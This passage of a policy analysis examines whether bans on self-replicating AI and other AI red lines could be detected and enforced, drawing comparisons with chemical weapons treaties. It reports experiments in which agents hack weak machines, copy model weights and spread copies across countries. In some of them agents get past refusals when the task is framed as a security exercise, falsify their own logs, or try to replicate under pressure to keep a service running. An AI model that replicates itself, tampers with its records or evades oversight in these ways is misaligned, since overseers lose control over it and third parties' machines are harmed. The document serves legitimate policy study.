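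| What the ban forbids | Main trace | Detection | Identification | Attribution | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a capable system | Test results held by the developer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.95 | over 10 × gain |
| Publishing its weights | The published model itself | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | over 1.2 × gain |
| Launching unauthorized copies | Computing use, payments, network activity | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | over 15 × gain |

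Publishing the weights (the file of trained parameters) is by far the easiest breach to prove, because everyone knows who published the model and any laboratory can download and test it. But nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. If a company releases a model only through its own servers, outsiders can still test it, but the company can block the tests or change the model.

A ban on building self-replicating systems would depend on tests that companies choose to run. The Global Call cites the companies' safety frameworks as evidence that behavioral red lines are already coming into effect. But *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) points out that these frameworks now give replication less weight. Anthropic originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint"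 in 2024, and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that does not affect whether it can release a model.

### From Fudan to RepliBench

Researchers at Fudan University announced in December 2024 that AI had already crossed this line. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested two downloadable models, each with about 70 billion parameters and connected to software that let it run commands. They told each system to start a second running copy of itself on the same machine. Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in 9. In one failed trial, a system shut down its own model while trying to clear a conflict between programs.

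The same group then tested 32 systems ten times each. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) report that 11 of them could copy themselves, including one with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. To succeed, a system had to log in to a target device, transfer its files, start the model there and start the program that lets the model act.

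The task in the Fudan trials was much easier than an escape would be, because the researchers had asked for the copy and supplied a target that the system had permission to use. The trials therefore showed an ability that the Beijing statement would forbid, but not an unauthorized act. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) adds that the larger study did not demonstrate replication from end to end.

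RepliBench, a set of tests that Britain's AISI published in April 2025, has 20 families of tasks covering four stages: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out, running them on new computers and staying in operation. On 15 of the 20, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, which requires a success rate of only about 7% per attempt. The models tested could rent cloud computers but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

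RepliBench tested the stages separately, so it could not show whether a model would get through all of them in a row. Uuk and colleagues counted RepliBench as evidence against autonomous replication and the larger Fudan study as evidence for it, so they rated the evidence as a whole "speculative". But they assessed only models available up to mid-2025, and newer models have since far surpassed those. According to Air and colleagues, AISI's measure of replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

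### The tests of 2026

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research tested the stages together. They told agents to break into another machine, install a model there and check that it responded. The table leaves out runs in which the agent refused, which were 77 of the 124 runs with the largest Qwen model.

| Model | Took control of the machine | Copied the weights | Produced a working copy |
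|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 30 of 47 | 9 of 47 | 9 of 47 |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 28 of 48 | 27 of 48 | 16 of 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 of 36 | 35 of 36 | 29 of 36 |

Claude had no access to its own weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers, so it installed the larger Qwen model instead. A stronger model was therefore installing a weaker one, which the Beijing statement's definition of copying would not cover. Even so, the improvement was fast. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, had produced a working copy in only 2 of 36 runs.

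In another test, the researchers gave the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model a single prompt on a machine in Canada. The model copied itself to a machine in the United States, and its copies then replicated to Finland and India in turn. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help.

These machines were easy targets because each had one simple flaw and no defenses, and the researchers had told the agent where to find the flaw. The agents also needed servers with powerful graphics chips, which only a small fraction of servers on the internet have.

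In October 2026, Anthropic's researchers tested whether an AI model could run on cheap household devices instead of in a datacenter. They split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). The model produced 0.39 tokens a second (Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*), so a 300-word answer would take about 17 minutes. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, conclude that small models may be only months away from copying themselves across such devices.

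The researchers also planted a self-copying agent on one of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Notes left by earlier copies for later ones raised these models' success at the setup stage from 45% to as much as 84%. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of this year if they keep improving at their historical rate.

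Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, objected that Anthropic had "engineered" the experiment to succeed. The researchers' own software launched the agents, which had instructions to spread, and the target machines required no password. According to Saxton, Anthropic's researchers themselves call the results an upper bound and write that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

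Kurtzer is right that the October test shows little about breaking into machines. Palisade did test break-ins, though only on weak targets. Neither test showed a system that finds its own targets, gets past real defenses and keeps its copies running while people try to remove them.

There is also little evidence that current systems would try to replicate unprompted. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests. But in a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, cited by Air and colleagues, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when under pressure to keep a service running.

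Replication can spread even if most attempts fail. The number of copies grows as long as

attempts per copy × chance of success > 1,

where the attempts are those that a copy makes before someone removes it. At the 27-billion-parameter model's success rate of 33%, four attempts would be enough. If only one machine in 50 were as weak as Palisade's targets, a copy would need about 150 attempts. Air and colleagues found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. Even if every failed attempt took as long, 150 of them would take three to six days, and companies typically need ten days to detect an intruder. This is a rough calculation, and the spread would slow as vulnerable machines ran out.

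### The evidence that copies leave

Unauthorized copies would leave plenty of evidence, most of it on other people's computers. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual use of graphics chips and scanning of networks as signs. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, but AI companies move files of this size every day. The agents also chose different transfer methods and settings from one run to the next, so defenders could not search for one fixed pattern.

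A system that rented its computers would also leave payment records. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that earns money and buys computing power for its own copies. Without a legal identity, it would struggle to open a bank account, so it would need cloud companies that accept cryptocurrency. Requiring cloud companies to identify their customers would make renting harder, consistent with the trouble models had with identity checks in RepliBench, but it would not stop a system from using stolen computers.

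The owner of a hijacked TV box might never notice the infection, but security companies could. In July 2025 Google sued the operators of BadBox 2.0, a network of more than 10 million infected Android devices, many of them off-brand TV boxes. The infected boxes had to communicate with their operators, and investigators could trace that communication. An AI model running on the boxes could need much less outside contact, although its parts on different boxes would still have to exchange data.

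If the number of infected machines doubled every three days, in line with Zhou and Freeman's estimate of a doubling time of days, one machine would become about ten after ten days, a thousand after a month and a million after two months. Defenders could most easily remove the copies in the first weeks, when there would be very few to notice.

To identify a breach, investigators would have to rule out a human intruder, because criminals also hijack servers to run AI models. A seized copy could help them do this. In Palisade's chain, each copy passed the original prompt to the next, so anyone who captured one machine could have read the instructions that started the chain. However, agents can delete or falsify such records, as some of OpenAI's did in July.

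Investigators could not tell from the prompt who wrote it. If the copies ran a company's unpublished model, investigators would know where the weights came from, but not whether the model had escaped or someone had stolen it. If the copies ran a downloadable model, millions of people could have launched them. Uuk and colleagues warn that the most severe incidents may be impossible to detect, attribute or recover from.

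### Self-improvement inside a laboratory

An AI system can help build its successor on its developer's own computers without breaking into anything. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. Engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued that this was leading toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design, build and train their own successors.

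People still choose the goals and approve the training runs, so this probably does not breach the Global Call's line. But human involvement can shrink gradually, with no single day on which the company crosses the line. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Anthropic thinks each version of Claude could eventually build the next "without human involvement".

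Outsiders can look for signs such as a company releasing better models more often, hiring fewer researchers or shifting chips from customers to internal experiments. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic predicts that if models could fully improve themselves, computing power would almost entirely determine the pace of progress and engineers would move into oversight. A company whose progress kept speeding up while its research staff shrank would therefore deserve suspicion.

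All these signs have innocent explanations, such as a good year for human researchers or a large delivery of chips. OpenAI's pretraining figures showed faster progress this year but not what caused it.

Even an inspector with access to the laboratory would have trouble applying the words "without explicit human authorization", because the authorization is a record that the company writes and keeps. The authorization can also be very broad. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that the organization deploying an agent write its replication policy in advance, because agents copy themselves too quickly for anyone to decide each case. That is practical, but a policy that allowed an agent to start "as many copies as the task requires" could authorize a million copies without anyone considering them individually.

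Real approvals can also involve little review. If engineers ship eight times as much code and spend the same number of hours reviewing it, each line gets an eighth of the review time on average, but an inspector would still see a name and a time next to every change. The Beijing statement's requirement of human assistance is stricter, but a company could satisfy it by having someone press a button to start each training run.

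A company could also write the authorization after the event. To avoid this suspicion, it could send a regulator a digital fingerprint of each authorization before the work began. The fingerprint would not reveal the document's contents, but it would no longer match if the company later changed the document. This would prove when someone gave permission, but not how carefully they considered the decision.

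A public register would work better for copies than internal permission. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests that legislation could require agents to register, and that the responsible company could be liable for whatever an unregistered copy does. Registered agents would have to report any unregistered ones they encountered. An investigator who found a running copy could look it up instead of asking its owner for paperwork. The register would be little help in detecting self-improvement, since a company could register each new model without disclosing whether an AI had designed it.

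### Can the ability be banned?

Critics of a ban on the ability to self-replicate argue that copying a model is ordinary software work. It involves logging in to a server, moving files, installing a program and checking that it runs, which system administrators do routinely and companies buy AI agents to do. The larger Fudan study supports this objection. Only models that scored above a certain level on a general test could copy themselves, and success correlated with better reasoning, language and instruction-following.

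The objection is strong because a developer that removed the ability would probably have to remove much of what makes an agent useful. Under the Beijing statement, developers should demonstrate that their systems will not cross the line, but no developer of a good programming agent could honestly show that the agent lacks these skills. Z.ai, which developed the model that reached all eight devices, GLM-5.2, has signed the Global Call, although signing does not mean endorsing any particular red line.

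Training a model to refuse is a weaker measure that leaves the skills in place. Qwen's refusals in the Palisade tests were inconsistent, and the researchers could get around them by describing the task as a security exercise. Anyone who downloads a model can also train the refusals away.

The act of self-replication can still be banned, as the World Economic Forum list proposes, even if the capability is not. Investigators would then have to show that an unauthorized copy was running on a particular computer, and would not have to argue about what a model might be able to do. But their best evidence would come only once copies were already running, and those copies could make more.

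Governments could also require a company that runs its own models to keep the weights where its agents cannot reach them. This duty would apply earlier and would not depend on what the model can do, and an auditor could test compliance. In the Palisade tests, Claude could install Qwen's weights but not its own, because its own were out of reach. The duty would not stop an agent from spreading someone else's model, as Claude did with Qwen.

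Nothing similar works for published weights, because whoever downloads them controls the computer they run on. A government that wanted to prevent downloadable models from replicating would have to stop developers from publishing them. Defenders would then lose these models too, including Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in.

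## Whether the chemical record favors AI red lines whose breaches leave traces

The table compares the five AI lines with gas attacks and secret chemical production. It assumes that the violator tries to hide the breach and that outsiders cannot see the violator's records. In the first three columns, low means a chance of up to about 30% and high means more than about 70%, using the same illustrative numbers as before.

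| Breach | Detection | Identification | Attribution | Timeliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas attack | High: many people fall ill at once | High: laboratories know what common agents leave in blood and soil | High: weapon fragments usually point to one army | Medium: too late for the victims, but early enough to prevent more attacks |
| Secret chemical production | Low: plants look like ordinary industry | Medium: samples help, but many ingredients have civilian uses | High: the plant is on a government's territory | Low: exposure often took a decade or more |
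| AI deciding on a nuclear launch | Low: only software and standing orders change | Low: a program that advises can look like one that decides | High: a command system belongs to one state | Low: the first sign may be a launch |
| Autonomous cyberattack | High: victims usually notice damage or an intruder | Low: only the attacker's records show who made the decisions | Medium: mistakes expose some attackers, but others plant false clues | Medium: victims can restore systems but not recover stolen secrets |
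| AI-enabled mass persuasion | Low: each reader sees only a few messages | Low: lawful campaigns use similar messages and tools | Medium: leaks and platform data sometimes expose the operator | Low: the vote may be over before investigators finish |
| Training past a threshold | High: a large site uses as much power as a town | Low: a banned run looks like ordinary computing | High: the site has a known owner, though a tenant is harder to name | Low: a developer can finish and copy the model within weeks |
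| Self-replicating AI, once copies are running | High: copies use other people's computers | Medium: a seized copy may contain its original instructions | Low: anyone can launch a downloadable model | Low: copies can spread before anyone starts removing them |

### Does AI repeat the chemical pattern?

Outsiders usually saw large gas attacks, but production of the weapons often stayed hidden. AI development is also easier to hide than the size of a training run suggests. A site with tens of thousands of chips is hard to miss, and foreign intelligence agencies noticed Iraq's chemical weapons complex near Samarra, but finding a building doesn't necessarily reveal what happens inside it. Inspectors have one advantage with AI, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips, while many firms around the world sell the ingredients of chemical weapons.

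The pattern breaks down for use. A government could hand launch authority to an AI system without anyone abroad noticing.

A breach is easier to observe when the evidence ends up with someone the violator does not control. This is a better guide to visibility than whether the ban covers development or use. A gas attack leaves evidence in the victims' blood, a cyberattack leaves it on the victim's computers, and self-replicating systems leave it on other people's machines. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives the evidence to everyone, so release can be easier to observe than either development or use. A government that changes its launch procedures keeps all the evidence, which makes a breach harder to observe.

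The people who hold the evidence must also be able to interpret it. Millions of voters may receive messages from a covert persuasion campaign, but usually only the platform can tell that the same operator runs the accounts sending them.

### The case for observable lines

In the Second World War, the main European enemies kept gas off the battlefield without working out detailed terms. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explains in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, why this limit was easy to find. Enemies who can hardly talk need a rule that each can expect the other to choose. A rule of "no gas" avoids the questions that "some gas" would raise about how much, where and in what circumstances. A rule that allowed gas only against soldiers, or only in defense, might have made sense, but each side would have had to guess that the other had the same rule in mind.

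Schelling sees the same logic in the Korean War, where the line between atomic and all other weapons held. A limit on the size of atomic bombs would have been much harder for the two sides to settle on without talking. Such rules also last because both sides know that if they break one, they may not find another in time to stop the war from widening.

Governments had already tried a partial ban on gas, an 1899 declaration that outlawed only gas released by projectiles. Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915, which Lamberth and Scharre consider technically allowed. They find that total bans have generally held better in wartime than partial ones, such as the early limits on bombing and submarines.

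Schelling's argument is about simplicity, but a simple rule may still be hard to check. "No AI in launch decisions" is fairly simple, but outsiders could hardly see a breach. A limit on training compute is easier to check, but where to set it is a matter of degree, and existing rules or proposals already use 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. Negotiators can agree on a number in peacetime, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in several complicated missile treaties. But Lamberth and Scharre point out that those treaties needed only two parties and did not have to hold during a war.

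Reciprocity gives a more direct reason to prefer observable red lines. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, James Morrow (2007) argues that countries at war enforce these agreements by answering violations with violations. He finds that reciprocity is stronger when both sides have ratified the treaty. Democracies that ratify are more likely to comply, but ratification makes no difference to how other governments behave.

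To test the theory, Morrow and his assistants recorded how each country treated each of its enemies in wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion to the 1991 Gulf War, as he describes in *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009). They covered nine subjects, including prisoners, civilians, and chemical and biological weapons. France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War and Germany's treatment of French prisoners are separate cases. States generally followed the chemical treaties, while limits on attacking civilians generally failed. Lamberth and Scharre report that across 48 wars, violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and they quote Morrow's conclusion that "unilateral restraint is rare".

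A victim can respond only to the breaches it notices. In Morrow's model of the battlefield, soldiers who would suffer badly from an enemy's violation may break the rule themselves because they expect the enemy to break it. Similarly, under an AI ban that nobody can check, a government that suspected its rival of training a banned model might start training its own, even if the rival had complied. Observable red lines therefore also help by letting states see that others are keeping the agreement.

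Morrow also works out when breaking a rule pays. Leaving aside retaliation, a government gains from a violation if

added cost ÷ added chance of winning the battle < value of winning it − value of losing it.

Suppose using gas would raise an army's chance of winning a battle by 5 percentage points but leave it 2 units worse off in other ways. Gas is then worth using only if winning the battle, rather than losing it, improves the expected outcome of the war by more than 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 units. Early in a long war, the difference might be only 10 units, so gas would not be worth using. If one more victory would end the war, the difference might be 100 units, and gas would be worth using. The winner would also have no retaliation to fear. A government that believed one more training run would give it a decisive lead would face the same temptation, and the threat of reciprocity would do little to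 stop it.

Morrow's results may not apply to secret programs in peacetime, because in a war each side watches the other closely and usually knows who attacked it. Historians can also count only the violations that left some record, so it is hard to test whether reciprocity fails when breaches are invisible.

### Why armies held back from gas

There are several other explanations for the restraint with gas, and most depend less on visibility.

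Lamberth and Scharre weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible people consider it. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, but the states that have them find them too useful to give up. Gas was easier to renounce. In the First World War it injured more than a million people but caused only about 1% of military deaths, and soldiers soon had masks. Commanders still saw some use for it. In June 1940 Britain prepared to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed on its beaches, despite its promise not to use gas first.

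Fear of retaliation also helps explain where armies did use gas. Italy used it in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used it in China from the late 1930s, both against enemies that could not retaliate with gas. Foreign Red Cross doctors treated victims of the Italian attacks and reported what they saw, but this visibility alone did not protect the Ethiopians. The League of Nations had imposed sanctions on Italy for the invasion, but it never extended them to oil.

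Germany had nerve agents that the Allies knew nothing about. When Hitler considered using them in 1943, the chemist Otto Ambros told him that the Allies probably had them too. The Allies had none, but the fear that they did may have helped to deter him. In this case, secrecy about production made an attack look riskier, which counts against the view that restraint depends on openness.

In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to study a large gas attack on Germany. Their planners advised against it, partly because Germany could retaliate against British cities and gas would slow the Allied advance. Churchill complained that he could not fight "the parsons and the warriors at the same time", but he gave way.

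Fear of retaliation cannot be the whole explanation, because Britain and Germany also feared retaliation for bombing cities, and their restraint still collapsed. Lamberth and Scharre describe how German bombers hit central London by mistake in August 1940, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler then began the Blitz.

The political scientist Jeffrey Legro compares gas, bombing and submarine warfare in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995). He attributes much of the difference between them to military culture, meaning each service's beliefs about how to fight. The leaders of Britain's air force had built it around bombing the enemy's homeland, so they were ready to begin once the limits weakened. The armies had little enthusiasm for gas and had not prepared seriously to use it first.

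In December 1943, German aircraft bombed the Italian port of Bari and hit an American ship secretly carrying mustard gas, accidentally releasing gas that killed at least 80 people. Doctors who did not know about the cargo had to consider whether the Germans had dropped the gas. An American army doctor traced it to the ship within weeks, and nobody retaliated. Legro's theory would predict this restraint, but correctly identifying the source also helped.

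Richard Price gives more weight to morality. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), he argues that the 1899 declaration marked gas as illegitimate before anyone had an effective gas weapon, and that governments later came to treat its use as uncivilized. The war in the Pacific partly supports his argument. By 1945 Japan had little ability to retaliate against the United States, and American planners considered using gas against Japanese troops in caves and bunkers. The United States never used it, although it burned down much of Tokyo and dropped two atomic bombs. A taboo specific to gas fits these facts better than a general reluctance to kill civilians does. But the American military had also done little to prepare for starting a gas war, as Legro's theory would predict.

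Taboo and reciprocity are hard to separate. The Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* describes soldiers who treat prisoners humanely "because that's what makes us different". Their reason is moral, but it also depends on others recognizing the soldiers as lawful.

Two of these explanations depend on visibility, since nobody can retaliate against an attack or condemn it without knowing about it. Visibility mattered much less if armies avoided gas because they found it unhelpful or disliked it. The chemical record therefore shows that a ban on visible attacks can hold when several other conditions are also favorable, but we cannot tell from it how much visibility contributed.

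The AI lines also rank very differently on Lamberth and Scharre's test than on a test of visibility. Most governments would gain little by letting an AI decide on a nuclear launch, and many people are horrified by the idea, so a ban might hold even though breaches would be nearly invisible. A self-replicating system that its makers cannot control has little obvious military value either. Powerful models and cyberattacks are easier to detect, but governments want them badly. A ban on covert persuasion does poorly on both tests, because such persuasion is cheap, useful to governments and hard to see.

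### The case against choosing lines by visibility

Drafters who favor red lines whose breaches are visible may end up banning less dangerous acts. Suppose a breach of one ban would cause 1,000 units of harm, and a breach of another would cause 10. If the first ban stopped 2% of attempted breaches, it would prevent 20 units of harm per attempt on average. If the second stopped 60%, it would prevent 6. A weakly enforced ban on AI launch decisions could therefore prevent more harm than a well-enforced ban on something milder, as long as the weakly enforced ban did not give other states false confidence.

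Limits on visible things can also push competition toward whatever they leave unrestricted. After the great powers limited their battleships by treaty in 1922, they competed in building heavy cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not restrict. A limit on pretraining could similarly push AI laboratories toward reinforcement learning.

A prohibited use of AI may also become visible too late to contain the harm. A gas attack kills people, but it does not automatically lead to another. Self-replicating AI systems could keep spreading after investigators found the first copy, and a nuclear war could be over before anyone investigated whether a person had ordered the launch.

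Finally, other states may do nothing. The deterrence condition can include this by adding *w*, the chance that they impose the penalty once they know who is responsible:

gain < *p* × *w* × penalty.

In the earlier example, a gas attack had a *p* of 0.68 and a hidden chemical weapons factory had a *p* of 0.13. If *w* were only 0.1 for the attack, because the attacker had powerful allies, the penalty would have to exceed about 15 times the gain to deter it. If *w* were 0.6 for the factory, a penalty of 13 times the gain would be enough, so the better-hidden breach would be slightly easier to deter. Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s were close to the first case, since the UN confirmed them and imposed no sanctions.

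Defenders of observable lines can reply that a visible breach at least gives other states a chance to act. After the Ghouta attack, the threat of American airstrikes led to the removal of Syria's declared stockpile. Visibility can also raise *w*, because leaders find it harder to ignore an attack their voters have seen. But this works best when the harm produces pictures of victims, which a banned training run would not.

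### Making a hidden breach easier to see

Governments can make a breach easier to observe by banning something visible that accompanies the hidden danger, requiring records, or adding a ban at another stage.

Lamberth and Scharre suggest regulating physical features instead of software. If states feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, because an observer cannot easily tell an autonomous drone from an ordinary one. Several Cold War treaties similarly banned or limited whole classes of missiles because it was harder to check which ones carried nuclear warheads. But a rule this broad also forbids weapons that nobody is worried about, and states will resist it if they value those weapons.

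States could take nuclear weapons off alert, as Presidents Bush and Gorbachev did with bombers and hundreds of missiles in 1991. This would reduce the time pressure that makes a hasty handover of launches to AI tempting, but it would not prove that no handover had happened. Satellites can detect bombers leaving their runways, but it is much harder to tell from above whether a missile in a silo is ready to fire. Any state could also put its weapons back on alert in a crisis.

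Training compute is an observable proxy for dangerous capabilities. Lamberth and Scharre think chip restrictions could work even if some chips leaked, because a violator needs many chips for a single effort. Better training methods reduce that number every year, so compute is probably most useful as a proxy now.

Records would help mainly with identification, which is low for four of the five AI lines. If operators had to keep logs of what their agents did, investigators could check whether an AI or a person made the main decisions in a cyberattack. Failing to keep a log would also be a breach, and often easier to prove than the attack itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses declarations in a similar way, and its members suspended several of Syria's rights partly because Syria had not completed its declaration. Records help less when a government hides the whole site or when an agent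 can alter its own logs.

The other option is to combine a ban on use with a ban on production, as chemical law did when the Convention entered into force in 1997, 69 years after the Geneva Protocol. A violator then has to escape discovery twice. If the two chances of exposure are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and they are independent, the combined chance is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

For a chemical weapons factory followed by a gas attack, this gives a chance of exposure of about 0.72, only slightly more than for the attack alone. The production ban adds little to the chance of eventually exposing the violator, but it may expose the program before anyone dies. For self-replicating AI, the illustrative chances of exposure were about 0.10 for building a capable system and 0.06 for launching unauthorized copies. The combined chance is 0.15, which reduces the penalty needed for deterrence from over 15 times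 the gain for the launch alone to about 6.5 times. Pairing the bans therefore adds most to deterrence when breaches of each are unlikely to be exposed. The calculation overstates the benefit if the same secrecy protects both stages.

Pairing a ban on use with a ban on production also has a strategic drawback. Under the Geneva Protocol, states could keep gas to deter an enemy from using it. A production ban removes that deterrent, so compliant states depend more on inspectors and other kinds of retaliation. A state that gave up powerful AI models might have no good way to respond if a rival secretly kept one. A combined ban therefore needs better monitoring than a ban on use alone, and a government that doubts the monitoring may refuse to join.

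### What countries have banned so far

Existing laws and guidelines rarely address how to detect a breach. In their August 2026 study of the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions on general-purpose AI. Of these, 90 concern a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome, such as a specified harm. About half of the use bans are legally binding, compared with a fifth of the capability bans.

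About 56% of the prohibitions do not address who would notice a breach. Of the rest, more than half leave the regulated organization to monitor itself, and 30% do not name a monitor. Only 14% of this group, or about 8 of the 127 prohibitions, identify an outside monitor.

Absolute bans, which come closest to red lines, do worst on detection, with 27 of 39 including no way to detect a breach. Schwab and colleagues explain that absolute bans tend to be in criminal laws and ethics charters, which rely on complaints, ordinary policing or damage to a violator's reputation. Conditional bans more often belong to a system that already has a regulator. This is a practical problem for Schelling's preference for all-or-nothing rules, because legislators who write a simple ban often don't add a way to detect breaches.

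These countries also offer little for treaty negotiators to copy on the most dangerous capabilities. The study found one prohibition on helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on offensive cyber capability. No prohibition sets a capability level at which it takes effect. On loss of control, New South Wales limits self-replication, India requires human approval for critical autonomous actions, and the United Arab Emirates has an ethical rule against AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people. These rules share no threshold or trigger, so states have no obvious common rule to adopt.

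Schwab and colleagues point out that a ban on a capability can at least take effect before release, because developers can test for the capability. That is useful for commercial products, but it requires someone to have access to the model.

The study leaves out the United States and China, where developers build most of the leading models. It also excludes military and national security rules, so it cannot show how governments handle nuclear command or their own cyberattacks. It examines what the texts require, not what happens in practice, and a capable police force may enforce a criminal law that never mentions detection. The researchers chose the jurisdictions deliberately and stopped collecting documents on 30 July 2026, so the percentages do not describe the world as a whole.

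### Autonomous weapons as a current test

The talks on autonomous weapons show how hard it can be to tell whether a use-based line has been breached, even when the attack is visible. A drone strike leaves a crater, wreckage and often a video, but these usually don't show whether a person chose the target. Investigators who recovered the drone's computer might learn that the drone could select targets by itself, but not whether the operator had switched that function on. In the table's terms, detection would be high and identification low.

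On 21 November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to spend two years working on an international instrument. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that some countries objected to the word "negotiate" and accepted "elaborate" instead. The conference president, Julien Thoni, said the process should work out which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which it allows subject to regulation. The aim is therefore closer to a partial limit, which Schelling called "some gas", than to a complete ban, which he called "no gas".

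*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the final text ended up much weaker than what most countries wanted. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding agreement by 2028, and about a dozen countries wanted to finish within a year, but decisions required consensus. By two o'clock on the final morning, the draft still mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions" but no longer settled whether the result would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to "negotiate", and an hour and a half later both were gone. Løvold, who favors a treaty, also blames the United States for weakening the text.

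*ICRC president* (Spoljaric, 2026), a statement to the UN Security Council three days later by the head of the International Committee of the Red Cross, restated the aim that no weapon or method of war should put fighting beyond human control. The parties still have to decide what counts as control. An officer might approve each target, approve a list of targets in advance, or only choose the area in which a drone may search for targets.

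Lamberth and Scharre's suggested ban on all small armed drones would avoid that question, and a breach would be much easier to observe. But the ban would take away a weapon that armies in Ukraine use in enormous numbers. The drones' military value is probably a bigger obstacle here than the visibility of a breach, although the difficulty of proving who chose a target gives reluctant governments another reason to refuse.

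Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as they did on land mines. After talks under the same convention failed to produce a ban in 1996, sympathetic governments wrote their own treaty the following year, without requiring consensus. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Although the ban was simple and using mines carried a strong stigma, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to withdraw in 2025 because they feared a Russian invasion and wanted mines again.
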